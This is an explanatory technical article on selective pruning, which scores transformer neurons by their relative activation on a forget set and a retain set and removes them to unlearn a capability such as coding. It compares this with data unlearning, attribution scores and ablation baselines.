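# Selective pruning: finding the neurons a model needs for one kind of data, and removing them to make it unlearn

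## Neurons, pruning and the two meanings of unlearning

Selective pruning makes a trained neural network worse at one kind of task while leaving most of its other abilities in place. It compares how strongly each neuron responds to two collections of data, for example computer code and ordinary text, and deletes the neurons that matter much more for the code. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, describe the method for large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They wanted it because deleting the right neurons might remove a dangerous skill from a model, and because the pattern of damage might show whether particular neurons specialise in particular tasks. They tested it mainly on coding, a powerful skill that has good datasets and poses little risk in a research setting.

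The work grew out of an interest in modularity, the extent to which a language model has separate parts for separate tasks. Pochinkov posted a technical report on this question to an internet forum in March 2023. Later that year, *Dissecting Large Language Models*, a paper by Pochinkov and Schoots for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, presented the technique as a method of "machine unlearning". The longer paper followed as a preprint in March 2024. "Unlearning" already had a meaning that came from data protection, and researchers now use the word both for removing particular data from a model, such as a patient's records, and for removing an ability, such as writing code.

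### Inside a transformer layer

The language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum of the token vector and the layer outputs the residual stream. A layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix multiplication and adds its result back through another. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

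Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block is the simpler of the two, since it works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector x from the residual stream by a matrix W_in, applies a simple non-linear function σ to each of the resulting numbers separately, and carries the outcome back to the stream through a second matrix, W_out:

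f(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Every number that comes out of σ is the activation of one feed-forward neuron. In Meta's OPT models, which Pochinkov and Schoots used heavily, σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so a neuron is either off or on by some amount. Each neuron has its own row of W_in, which determines the inputs it responds to, and its own column of W_out, which is multiplied by the activation and added to the residual stream. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. According to Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, these blocks typically hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

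Some models, including Llama, use a "gated" variant in which the block applies two input matrices in parallel and multiplies their results together, number by number. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which studies models of this type, defines a neuron's activation as that product, just before the output matrix is applied.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each on a short vector of often 64 or 128 numbers. A head first multiplies the stream at every position by a matrix W_V, which gives a "value" vector for each token. It then takes a weighted average of these value vectors, with weights A that depend on how well the current token matches each of the others. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream. For the token at position i:

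z_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

output_i = W_O z_i

Pochinkov and Schoots treat each coordinate of z as a neuron too. They call these "pre-out" neurons because they measure the activations after the averaging and before the output matrix. They also tried measuring activations one step earlier, at the value vectors, and got almost identical results.

Knittel and Pfister describe the two kinds of unit in parallel, since in both cases a single number sets how strongly one column of an output matrix enters the stream. Others would not call a pre-out coordinate a neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word for values that come out of a function like σ and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". This distinction reflects a real difference, because σ acts on each coordinate separately and so ties the feed-forward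 block to one particular set of coordinates. There is no such function between W_V and W_O, so one could rotate the coordinates inside a head and reverse the rotation in W_O, which would change the pre-out neurons without changing what the model computes.

Pochinkov and Schoots tried something close to this by rewriting the two matrices using singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix into orthogonal directions. The accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model changed by at most 0.003 percentage points. So a finding that a pre-out neuron specialises in code depends partly on which coordinates training happened to produce, whereas the same finding about a feed-forward neuron concerns a unit defined by the network's own arithmetic.

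The residual stream has no fixed coordinates, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Pochinkov and Schoots doubt that its individual dimensions correspond to tasks, so they do not prune it. They also leave intact the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, to avoid blocking particular words in every context.

### Ablation and pruning

Researchers can find out what a neuron contributes through ablation, which means replacing its activation with an uninformative value and seeing what changes. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. To test how many earlier units a feed-forward neuron depends on, Knittel and Pfister kept a small set of those units, replaced the rest with their averages, and checked whether the neuron's activation stayed roughly the same. The choice of replacement matters because zero is neutral only for a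 neuron whose activation is normally near zero. Pochinkov and Schoots report that feed-forward activations have a large spike at zero, as do most pre-out activations.

Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained network, in practice usually by setting weights to zero, whereas an ablation experiment leaves the model unchanged once it ends. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights that seem dispensable, which leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, along with every weight into or out of them. For a feed-forward neuron, those weights are one row of W_in and one column of W_out.

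Engineers usually prune to make a model smaller while keeping its abilities. A sparser network takes less storage, computation and energy to run, so they look for the parts that contribute least to any task. Michel, Levy and Neubig showed in 2019, for example, that many attention heads could be removed without much loss in performance. Selective pruning is meant to make a model worse at one task, so it removes the parts that contribute a lot to that task and little to others. Whether the model gets smaller hardly matters. Pochinkov and Schoots remove whole neurons because they are interested in separability, meaning how far performance on one dataset can fall without performance on another falling too. If abilities can be separated by removing neurons, the network is to some degree modular. Removing scattered individual weights would make the results much harder to interpret in this way.

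The method therefore needs two datasets, a forget set on which performance should fall and a retain set on which it should stay the same. It scores each neuron by dividing the neuron's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set, then removes the neurons with the highest scores. In the main experiment, the forget set is source code from GitHub in many programming languages, and the retain set is the Pile, a large collection of general text. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out the text labelled as coming from GitHub. They expect that more thorough filtering would have improved the separation slightly.

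The retain set protects the model and also helps define what the method targets. With general text as the retain set and code as the forget set, the method targets neurons the model needs for code but not for prose. Pochinkov and Schoots also ran a version with Python as the forget set and code in general as the retain set. In that version, a neuron that helps with every programming language should get an unremarkable score, so only neurons specific to Python are candidates for removal.

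### Top-1 accuracy and perplexity

"Performance" in these experiments mostly means success at predicting the next token. Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the token the model ranks as most likely is the one that comes next. Perplexity also takes account of the model's confidence. The model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token at each position, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better, and it has no upper limit.

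Before pruning, the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters had a top-1 accuracy of 70.5% on code and 51.3% on the Pile. Its losses were 1.878 on code and 2.522 on the Pile (perplexities of about 6.5 and 12.5). Code looks easier to predict than prose on both measures, probably in part because so much of it is routine. Spaces, line breaks and brackets are among the most common tokens in the Python data. Both accuracy and loss measure next-token prediction, which is a proxy for the ability to write code, so a fall in accuracy on code doesn't directly show whether the model can still write a program that runs.

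### Data-influence unlearning and capability removal

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and one patient later withdraws hers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is still disputed whether this right applies to models trained on the data. The hospital can easily delete the record from its database, but removing the record's effect on the model is hard, because every training step builds on all the steps before it and nobody can identify which weights hold one person's data.

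Under the definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), the hospital must end up with a model that could plausibly have come from training without the patient's records. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares distributions of models rather than requiring one exact model. The first distribution covers the models that might result from training on the full data and then unlearning the records, and the second covers the models that might result from never using the records. Unlearning succeeds when the two distributions are identical. Later work often allows them to differ by a small tolerance.

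Retraining from scratch without the record meets the standard by construction, so other methods are measured against it. But it takes a lot of computation, too much to be practical for the largest models. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the training data into portions, training one model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose portion held the record, starting from a copy saved before it was trained on that record. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five) fell by more than 19 percentage points.

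A model can meet this standard and still produce the information that was removed. If the patient's diagnosis also appeared in a newspaper article that stays in the training data, a retrained model might still produce it, and that would count as correct behaviour. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about copyright, noting that removing every protected image of Spiderman from the training data does not guarantee that an image generator won't draw something that looks like him.

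A developer who wants a model that cannot write code has no list of records to withdraw. The model may have picked up the skill from code repositories, tutorials and forum answers, and dropping any one of these sources would barely affect the skill. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that "machine unlearning" typically refers to removing the influence of specific training data, but they use it to mean "removing ability on a dataset that exemplifies certain behaviour" or a skill such as coding. This is capability removal, and it applies whichever data taught the skill.

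The hospital's forget set is the patient's records, an exact subset of the training data, and its retain set is the rest of that data. The developer's forget set is a sample that represents the skill, which need not come from the model's training data. The developer wants performance on code to be as low as possible, whereas the hospital wants the model to behave like one retrained without the patient's records, so scoring far below that retrained model is as much a failure as scoring far above it. A model that refuses every question about the patient would succeed completely by the developer's measure but could still be influenced by her records.

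Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, think sharing the word is harmful and want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the hospital's problem. Their best example is a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written out by a competitor's model. If the company later has to unlearn that data, the model must stop reproducing the solutions and also lose any general mathematical skill that a model retrained without them would lack. Tests that only check for wrong answers on the original problems would not show whether that skill remains. As a compromise, Yoon and colleagues accept an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier has its own standard of evidence.

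By their definition, pruning away the ability to code is not machine unlearning. The disagreement is partly about labels, but it also matters in practice, because capability removal has no agreed reference equivalent to the retrained model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge from the model or only to suppress its effects on behaviour, and a fall in accuracy is compatible with either. Pochinkov and Schoots only hypothesise that their method is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They do compare their results with a retrained model when they remove single classes from an image classifier. The two meanings nearly coincide there, because the pictures labelled "rocket" are a definite set of training examples and are also what taught the classifier to recognise rockets.

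## How neurons are scored against two datasets

Selective pruning ranks neurons by a ratio of importances, so the ranking depends heavily on how one reduces a neuron's behaviour on a dataset to a single number. Pochinkov and Schoots compute this number from the neuron's activations alone. They assume that a neuron's activation stays at its default of zero on most inputs and moves away from zero on the inputs where the neuron contributes something.

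They base this assumption partly on the activations they plotted, which spike at zero, and on an earlier finding that more than 80% of inputs activate fewer than 10% of the feed-forward neurons in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They also argue from information theory that a unit with many different values can carry more information than one that almost always has the same value. And since they delete a neuron by fixing its activation at zero, its usual distance from zero is a natural first estimate of how much deleting it disturbs the model. The assumption holds less well in the attention blocks, where the activations of many pre-out neurons have heavy tails or two separate peaks, and some don't rest at zero.

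### Four measures of importance

Let z(d) be a neuron's activation at token d of a dataset D with N tokens, and let z̄ be its average activation over those tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots define four measures.

Share of positive activations: I_freq = (number of tokens with z(d) > 0) / N

Mean absolute activation: I_abs = (1/N) Σ |z(d)|

Root mean square: I_rms = √( (1/N) Σ z(d)² )

Standard deviation: I_std = √( (1/N) Σ (z(d) − z̄)² )

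These measures can rank the same neurons very differently. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.1 on every token, while another is at 0 on 99 tokens out of 100 and at 10 on the remaining one. Both have a mean absolute activation of 0.1. The share of positive activations is 1 for the steady neuron and 0.01 for the occasional one, but the root mean square is 0.1 for the steady neuron and 1 for the occasional one, because squaring gives large values extra weight. The standard deviation of the steady neuron is zero, so by that measure it would have no importance.

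That last result points to a mismatch between the standard deviation and pruning to zero. The root mean square measures an activation's typical distance from zero, while the standard deviation measures its typical distance from its average, z̄. The two are related by I_rms² = I_std² + z̄². A neuron whose activation was always 5 would have no importance by standard deviation, but setting it to zero would shift the block's output on every token. Since Pochinkov and Schoots prune neurons by setting them to zero, measures of distance from zero suit their method better.

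The share of positive activations doesn't help score attention neurons. Their pre-out activations can be negative as well as positive, because they don't pass through the activation function σ. Suppose a neuron's activation swings between −5 and 5 on code and between −0.01 and 0.01 on prose. It is positive about half the time on both, so its share is about the same even though its activations are 500 times as large on code. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore use only the other three measures for attention neurons. To score a whole attention head, they take the mean or median of its neurons' importances.

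Pochinkov and Schoots compared the measures by the largest difference each could produce between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text. The choice of measure hardly mattered for the feed-forward neurons of OPT, but it mattered a good deal for those of Galactica, Meta's language model for science. Mean absolute activation did well most consistently, so they used it for most of their experiments. When they swapped the datasets, aiming to remove general text prediction and keep code, it was no longer the best of the feed-forward scores, and some of the attention scores did worse than deleting neurons at random. The case for mean absolute activation is its results on a handful of models and tasks, and they suspect that better measures exist.

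### The selectivity score

Written out in full, the score of a neuron n is

Score(n) = I(D_forget, n) / (I(D_retain, n) + ε)

The small positive constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero, but it also affects the ranking. The table illustrates this with four invented neurons, giving their mean absolute activations, plain ratios, and scores with ε set to 0.01.

| Neuron | Forget set | Retain set | Ratio without ε | Score with ε = 0.01 |
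|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B is the most active neuron on the forget set, so a ranking on that set alone would delete it first. But B is just as active on the retain set, so deleting it would probably hurt performance on both. D is more active on the retain set than on the forget set. Without ε, C ranks first even though it is barely active on either set. Its ratio of 20 comes from dividing one tiny number by another, and a few unusual tokens in the sample could change it completely. With ε at 0.01, C's ratio drops to 1.8 and A ranks first, which makes sense because A is strongly active on the forget set and mostly inactive on the retain set.

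Any ε above 0.00125 ranks A above C. The right ε therefore depends on how large activations usually are, and the definition does not specify a value. An ε that suits one layer or model may be negligible in another, or so much larger than the retain-set importances that only forget-set activity affects the ranking.

A ratio has an advantage over raw activation size. Because OPT's activation function σ is ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the model computes. The neuron's activations become ten times as large, so a ranking by size would move it up the list even though its effect on the model is the same. The plain ratio doesn't change, because the factor of ten cancels.

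Published descriptions of the method differ on which importance goes on top of the ratio. The formal definition divides forget importance by retain importance, but Pochinkov and Schoots give the inverse where they describe feed-forward pruning in words and where they score attention heads. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), a follow-up on image classifiers and the language model Mistral 7B, also prints its formula with the retain set on top. (It also calls the mean absolute activation "mean absolute deviations", although the quantity measures distance from zero.) Inverting the ratio reverses the ranking, so the neurons to delete are then those with the lowest scores. Someone who used the inverted ratio but still removed the highest scorers would start with the neurons that matter most to the retain set relative to the forget set, damaging the abilities the retain set is there to protect.

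Pochinkov and Schoots also considered replacing the ratio with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If p is the distribution of a neuron's activations on one dataset and q its distribution on the other, the divergence is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

The divergence is large whenever the distributions differ, whichever dataset the neuron is more active on. Suppose a neuron's activations follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 on code and 1 on prose. The divergence of code from prose is about 2.9. If the standard deviations are swapped, it is still about 0.65, whereas identical distributions would give zero. A neuron that matters mainly for prose could therefore rank high on a list of neurons to delete for code. The divergence also takes a lot of computation and is hard to estimate,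 because it depends on the whole shape of each distribution. Some pre-out neurons in the smallest OPT model have activation distributions with two peaks, so a bell curve fitted to their average and spread would approximate them poorly.

### Collecting the activations

Pochinkov and Schoots calculate each score from a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions. They limit each text to 1,000 tokens, so the sample covers at least a hundred texts and no long document dominates it. They also tried samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 1 million. Larger samples made the pruning more precise but took proportionally longer, so they settled on 100,000 as a compromise.

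Scoring the neurons takes little memory because all four measures can be computed from running totals. For each neuron, the program can keep a count of positive values and the sums of z, |z| and z², update them after every token, and discard the activation. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in all, so storing every activation instead would take about 3.7 billion numbers for 100,000 tokens.

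Models that fill in blanks, such as RoBERTa, need a slightly different procedure because they don't predict every token. For RoBERTa, Pochinkov and Schoots chose 15% of the tokens at random and collected activations only at those positions. They hid 80% of the chosen tokens, replaced 10% with random ones and left 10% unchanged, which is roughly how RoBERTa is trained.

### What activation size leaves out

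None of the four measures includes a neuron's outgoing column w, which helps determine how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. A feed-forward neuron with activation z adds z·w. If z is 5 and w has a length of 0.001, the neuron adds a vector of length 0.005, and deleting it changes almost nothing. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 and a column of length 1 adds a vector twenty times as long.

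Multiplying each importance by the length of w addresses this only through ε, because the factor otherwise cancels between the numerator and denominator of the selectivity score. If neuron A in the table has an outgoing column of length 0.001, its weighted importances are 0.0009 and 0.0001, and with ε at 0.01 its score falls from 8.2 to about 0.09. In this version, ε screens out neurons that contribute little to the stream, whatever their activations.

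Selective pruning ignores a neuron's outgoing weights when scoring it, which mostly leads to wasted deletions. Deleting a neuron that has little effect on the model's output does no harm, but it uses up part of the pruning budget without reducing the model's ability to code. Neurons with very large outgoing weights are more worrying. Such a neuron could be nine times as active on code as on prose and still contribute substantially to prose, and the ratio alone would not reveal this.

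The direction of w matters too, because a strongly active neuron may push the model towards the wrong answer. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compares eight ways of picking the ten feed-forward neurons that contribute most to predicting a correct word, by setting those ten to zero and measuring how much the prediction worsens. The paper's own method did best, reducing the average probability of the correct word from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large, which has 184,320 feed-forward neurons, and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Picking neurons by their large activations worked poorly, and the paper suggests that these neurons may be supporting competing words.

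### Weights and gradients

Research on compressing models offers a simple way to bring weights in. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda, which scores the weight from input j to output i as

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all tokens in the sample. It equals I_rms multiplied by √N, so Wanda combines one of the activation measures above with the size of a weight.

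Sun and colleagues argue for using both weight size and input size with the example of a unit that has two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 1. The older approach, which removes the smallest weight, would remove w₁. But if x₁ is usually around 50 and x₂ around 1, the first term contributes 5 and the second only 1, so removing w₂ does less damage. Inputs do differ this much in large language models, where a few features can be about 100 times as large as typical ones. When they removed half the weights from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with weight size alone.

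Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights to preserve what a model can do. *ConceptPrune* (2024) instead uses the score to erase a concept from diffusion models, which generate images. It calculates the scores on prompts for that concept and removes the top-scoring percentage of the weights feeding each output. When weights are ranked by their scores on one dataset, the factor |W_ij| affects the ranking. Dividing a weight's score on one dataset by its score on another would cancel this factor, just as the length of w cancels in the neuron ratio.

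Wanda's score still stops at the output of a single matrix. It contains no information about what later layers do with that output, or whether the result makes the right token more likely. A gradient does. If L is the model's loss and z a neuron's activation, the derivative ∂L/∂z gives the rate at which the loss changes as z changes, through every later layer. Setting the neuron to zero should then change the loss by approximately

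L(0) − L(z) ≈ −z · ∂L/∂z

The size of this product, averaged over a dataset, gives an importance measure usually called activation times gradient. For a feed-forward neuron, ∂L/∂z is the dot product of the outgoing column w and the gradient of the loss at the block's output. The score is therefore small when w is tiny or points in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. Compression researchers have also found gradients useful. *Wanda++* (2025) builds them into the Wanda score and cites earlier work by Das and colleagues, who concluded that the gradient remains crucial even when weights and activations are also used.

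The approximation follows a straight line from the neuron's current value, and it can fail badly when the model is already confident. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve, where z is one neuron's activation and equals 10. The probability is almost exactly 1 and the curve is nearly flat, so activation times gradient is only about 0.0005, even though setting the neuron to zero would cut the probability to one half.

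### Attribution from zero to the full activation

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, deal with this by measuring the gradient at many points along the way. They wanted to find the neurons behind single facts in BERT, such as the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They give the model a sentence with the answer missing, scale a neuron's activation from zero up to its actual value z, and add up the gradients of the correct answer's probability. If P(v) is that probability when the neuron's activation is v, the attribution score is

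Attr = z ∫₀¹ P′(αz) dα ≈ (z/m) Σ P′(kz/m), for k = 1, …, m

They use m = 20 steps. With a single step, the formula reduces to activation times gradient. In the S-shaped example, 20 steps give about 0.44, close to the true change of 0.5.

For a single neuron, the integral equals P(z) − P(0), the difference between the probabilities before and after ablating the neuron. Gradients are useful because one calculation can produce them for many neurons at once, while direct ablation needs a separate run for each.

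Dai and colleagues then use several differently worded prompts for each fact to try to filter out neurons that respond to the wording. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that score at least a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they keep only the ones shared by a large proportion of the prompts, initially about 70%. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact.

They also ran the same procedure with raw activation in place of the attribution score. Setting the neurons chosen by attribution to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by a relative 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for the neurons chosen by activation. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31.17% for the neurons chosen by attribution and lowered it by 1.27% for those chosen by activation.

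This is strong evidence against picking neurons by activation size, but it doesn't count directly against selective pruning, because the activation baseline had no retain set. The neurons it picked were highly active on both kinds of prompts, averaging 2.47 on those that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random ones. That is a ratio of about 1.1, so they would have been rejected for low selectivity, as neuron B is. The neurons found by attribution averaged 0.485 on the relevant prompts and −0.018 on random ones. At least in this experiment, comparing the datasets could have corrected much of what was wrong with raw activation.

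The formula for knowledge neurons handles only one missing token, but a name or telephone number usually spans several. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) extended it in *DEPN* to find "privacy neurons" in BERT models trained on emails from the energy company Enron. They multiply the probabilities of all the private tokens, and a neuron's final score is the sum of each token's gradient divided by its probability. To protect many items together, they select the highest-scoring neurons for each private text, then set to zero the neurons selected for the most texts. Zeroing 200 neurons in BERT-base reduced "exposure", a measure of how highly the model ranks the true telephone number among the possible ones, from 15.74 to 9.78. Exposure uses a logarithm to base 2, so the true number's rank fell by a factor of about 60. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

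Unlike selective pruning, this procedure scores neurons only on the text to be forgotten, and the check on other emails comes afterwards. It also starts from zero, whereas *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which still uses this family of methods to locate knowledge neurons, measures the change from a baseline that can be nonzero.

### What each score costs

The scores differ mainly in whether they need gradients, and how many. A forward pass runs the model on a text. A backward pass then calculates the gradients and uses roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass and considerably more memory.

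| Score | Passes through the model | Data or time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Activation measures | Forward only | 100,000 predictions (Pochinkov and Schoots) |
| Weight times activation (Wanda) | Forward only | 128 text sequences (Sun and colleagues) |
| Activation times gradient | One forward and one backward | Depends on the sample |
| Attribution for a fact | 20 forward and 20 backward for each set of scaled neurons | 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts (Dai and colleagues) |
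| Attribution for private text | As above, over several tokens | 0.26, 1.59 and 7.66 hours for small, base and large BERT (Wu and colleagues) |

Wanda adds only a multiplication by weights already in memory, so it takes little more computation than the activation measures. Sun and colleagues report that calculating its scores can be 300 times faster than calculating those of SparseGPT, which must invert a large matrix for each layer.

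The time attribution takes is harder to estimate. Scaling one neuron at a time in BERT-base would take about 737,000 gradient calculations per prompt, too many for Dai and colleagues to have processed nine prompts in 13.3 seconds. Their program presumably scales many neurons together, in which case each score is a share of a joint effect and doesn't equal the result of ablating that neuron alone. Even so, they needed about 1.5 seconds per prompt. At that rate, scoring 100,000 separate predictions would take around 41 hours for one dataset, on a model far smaller than most of those that Pochinkov and Schoots pruned. Calculating gradients for a whole text's loss at once would reduce this time, but the 20 steps would remain.

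Wu and colleagues consider their version fast because it takes less than 5% of the time needed to fine-tune the model on the emails. That comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to erase a few dozen telephone numbers once. But selective pruning usually requires computing the scores many times, because Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate every neuron's importance after each round of deletions.

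## How the selected neurons are removed

Once the neurons have scores, Pochinkov and Schoots delete the highest scorers in rounds, checking the damage as they go:

1. Run the current model on samples of the forget set and the retain set, and calculate each neuron's importance on both.
2. Turn the two importances into a selectivity score.
3. Set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, for example the top 2%.
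4. Measure the pruned model's accuracy and perplexity on both datasets.
5. Stop if the results have reached a chosen limit. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the pruned model.

In their main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons per round for 50 rounds, until none were left, to see how the damage progressed from start to finish. Someone who wanted a usable model would stop earlier, when accuracy on the forget set had fallen far enough or accuracy on the retain set had fallen as far as they could accept. In an experiment on toxic text with GPT2-Large, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of the attention neurons per round and stopped after 13 rounds, once perplexity on Wikipedia articles had risen by 0.5. For comparison, they also deleted randomly chosen neurons.

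The constant ε in the selectivity score also keeps the score defined for deleted neurons. A deleted neuron has an importance of zero on both datasets, so its score would otherwise be zero divided by zero. With ε, the score is zero, which puts the neuron at the bottom of the next ranking.

### Which weights become zero

To delete a feed-forward neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots set its row of W_in, its entry in the bias b_in and its column of W_out to zero. They leave the output bias b_out unchanged because it belongs to the whole block. Zeroing the incoming weights and bias would be enough to remove the neuron's effect, because its activation becomes σ(0), which is zero for the activation functions in these models. Zeroing the column of W_out would also be enough, because the activation could then no longer affect the block's output.

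Zeroing both the incoming and outgoing weights matters if someone trains the model again. The gradient for the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, and the gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights. Since the activation and the outgoing weights are zero, both gradients are zero, and ordinary gradient descent can't restore the neuron. If further training brings the ability back, it must do so through the remaining neurons.

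Selective pruning removes a pre-out neuron from an attention head by zeroing the corresponding row of W_V, its bias entry and the matching column of W_O. It doesn't change the matrices that determine the attention weights A, so the head still draws on other positions in the text by the same rule, but it carries one fewer number from each.

Selective pruning leaves the token embeddings, position embeddings and final output matrix intact. "For" and "and" are among the 50 most common tokens in both the Pile and the Python data, so a change that blocked "for" in a Python loop would also block it in an English sentence.

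### Repeated and one-step pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots chose repeated scoring partly because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a removed part (self-repair). A neuron that was barely active on code in the intact model might become important after the first deletions, and only a new round of scoring would detect this. Repeated scoring is slower than scoring the neurons once and deleting the whole quota together. With 100,000 predictions from each of the two datasets, 50 rounds of scoring take 10 million predictions, compared with 200,000 for a single round.

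They compared the two approaches on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, counting a prediction as correct if the next token was among the model's ten most likely. One-step pruning did slightly better at first, but the difference was little more than the statistical error. Later, its accuracy on code rose again over several consecutive steps, even though each step removed more neurons. One possible explanation is that the scores, which were measured on the intact model, were out of date after heavy pruning, and some of the neurons still on the list were making code predictions worse. This evidence comes from one model and one pair of datasets, but it suggests that rescoring matters when many neurons are removed and makes little difference for the first few percent.

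Two other variations did not help. One was to prune attention neurons in the coordinates that singular value decomposition produces, in the hope that these would separate abilities more cleanly, but this may have made the pruning slightly worse. The decomposition orders directions by how strongly the head's combined matrix stretches its input, and that calculation does not distinguish code from prose.

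The other variation was a mean offset. When Pochinkov and Schoots deleted a neuron, they added its average contribution on the retain set to the output bias:

b_out′ = b_out + Σ z̄_n w_n

Here z̄_n is the average activation of deleted neuron n on the retain set, and w_n is its outgoing column. This has the same effect as fixing each deleted neuron at its average instead of at zero. It didn't work well in early tests on pre-out neurons. It had limited room to help, because the size of a neuron's average activation can't exceed its mean absolute activation. On the retain set, the mean absolute activation is the denominator of the selectivity score, and it tends to be small for the neurons the method selects.

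The same method works for a neuron fixed at any constant value a. The neuron adds the vector a·w at every position, so one can delete it and add that vector to the bias. Models without biases, such as Galactica, would need a bias added.

### The value that replaces an activation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested whether zero is the right constant to replace a neuron's activation with. They suggest that each neuron has a default activation, usually but not always zero, and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. To estimate the default, they sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. They call replacement with this value "peak ablation".

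They compared it with zero, the mean, and resampling, which uses activations from a different input. For the language models, the other input was random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT. For the image classifier, a vision transformer (ViT), it was random pixels. They picked attention neurons at random rather than by selectivity, and repeated each test with three random selections. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent with half the attention neurons ablated.

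| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 39.3 |

In Mistral, setting neurons to their peak value preserved about three percentage points more performance than setting them to zero. In the image classifier, the differences between peak, mean and zero were not statistically significant, and the choice of neurons mattered far more than the choice of constant. In RoBERTa, peak ablation no longer did better than zero ablation when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90% of the attention neurons. It left an accuracy of 6.4%, compared with 11.2% for zero. The clearest result is that resampling does much more damage than any of the constants when 50% of the neurons are ablated.

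For the feed-forward neurons of OPT, the question hardly arises, because the peak value and zero are practically the same.

Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the damage from ablation to two causes: the model loses the information the neuron was providing, and later layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training. Replacing the neuron's output with any constant removes the same information, since a constant doesn't vary with the text. The three-point gap between peak and zero ablation in Mistral must therefore come from abnormal inputs. When selective pruning lowers accuracy on code, the drop could likewise come partly from zeros disturbing later layers, and not only from the loss of something that code requires.

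### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to reduce the effect of abnormal inputs as far as a constant can. They replace a component's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at the constant a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Gradient descent improves a, starting from the component's mean.

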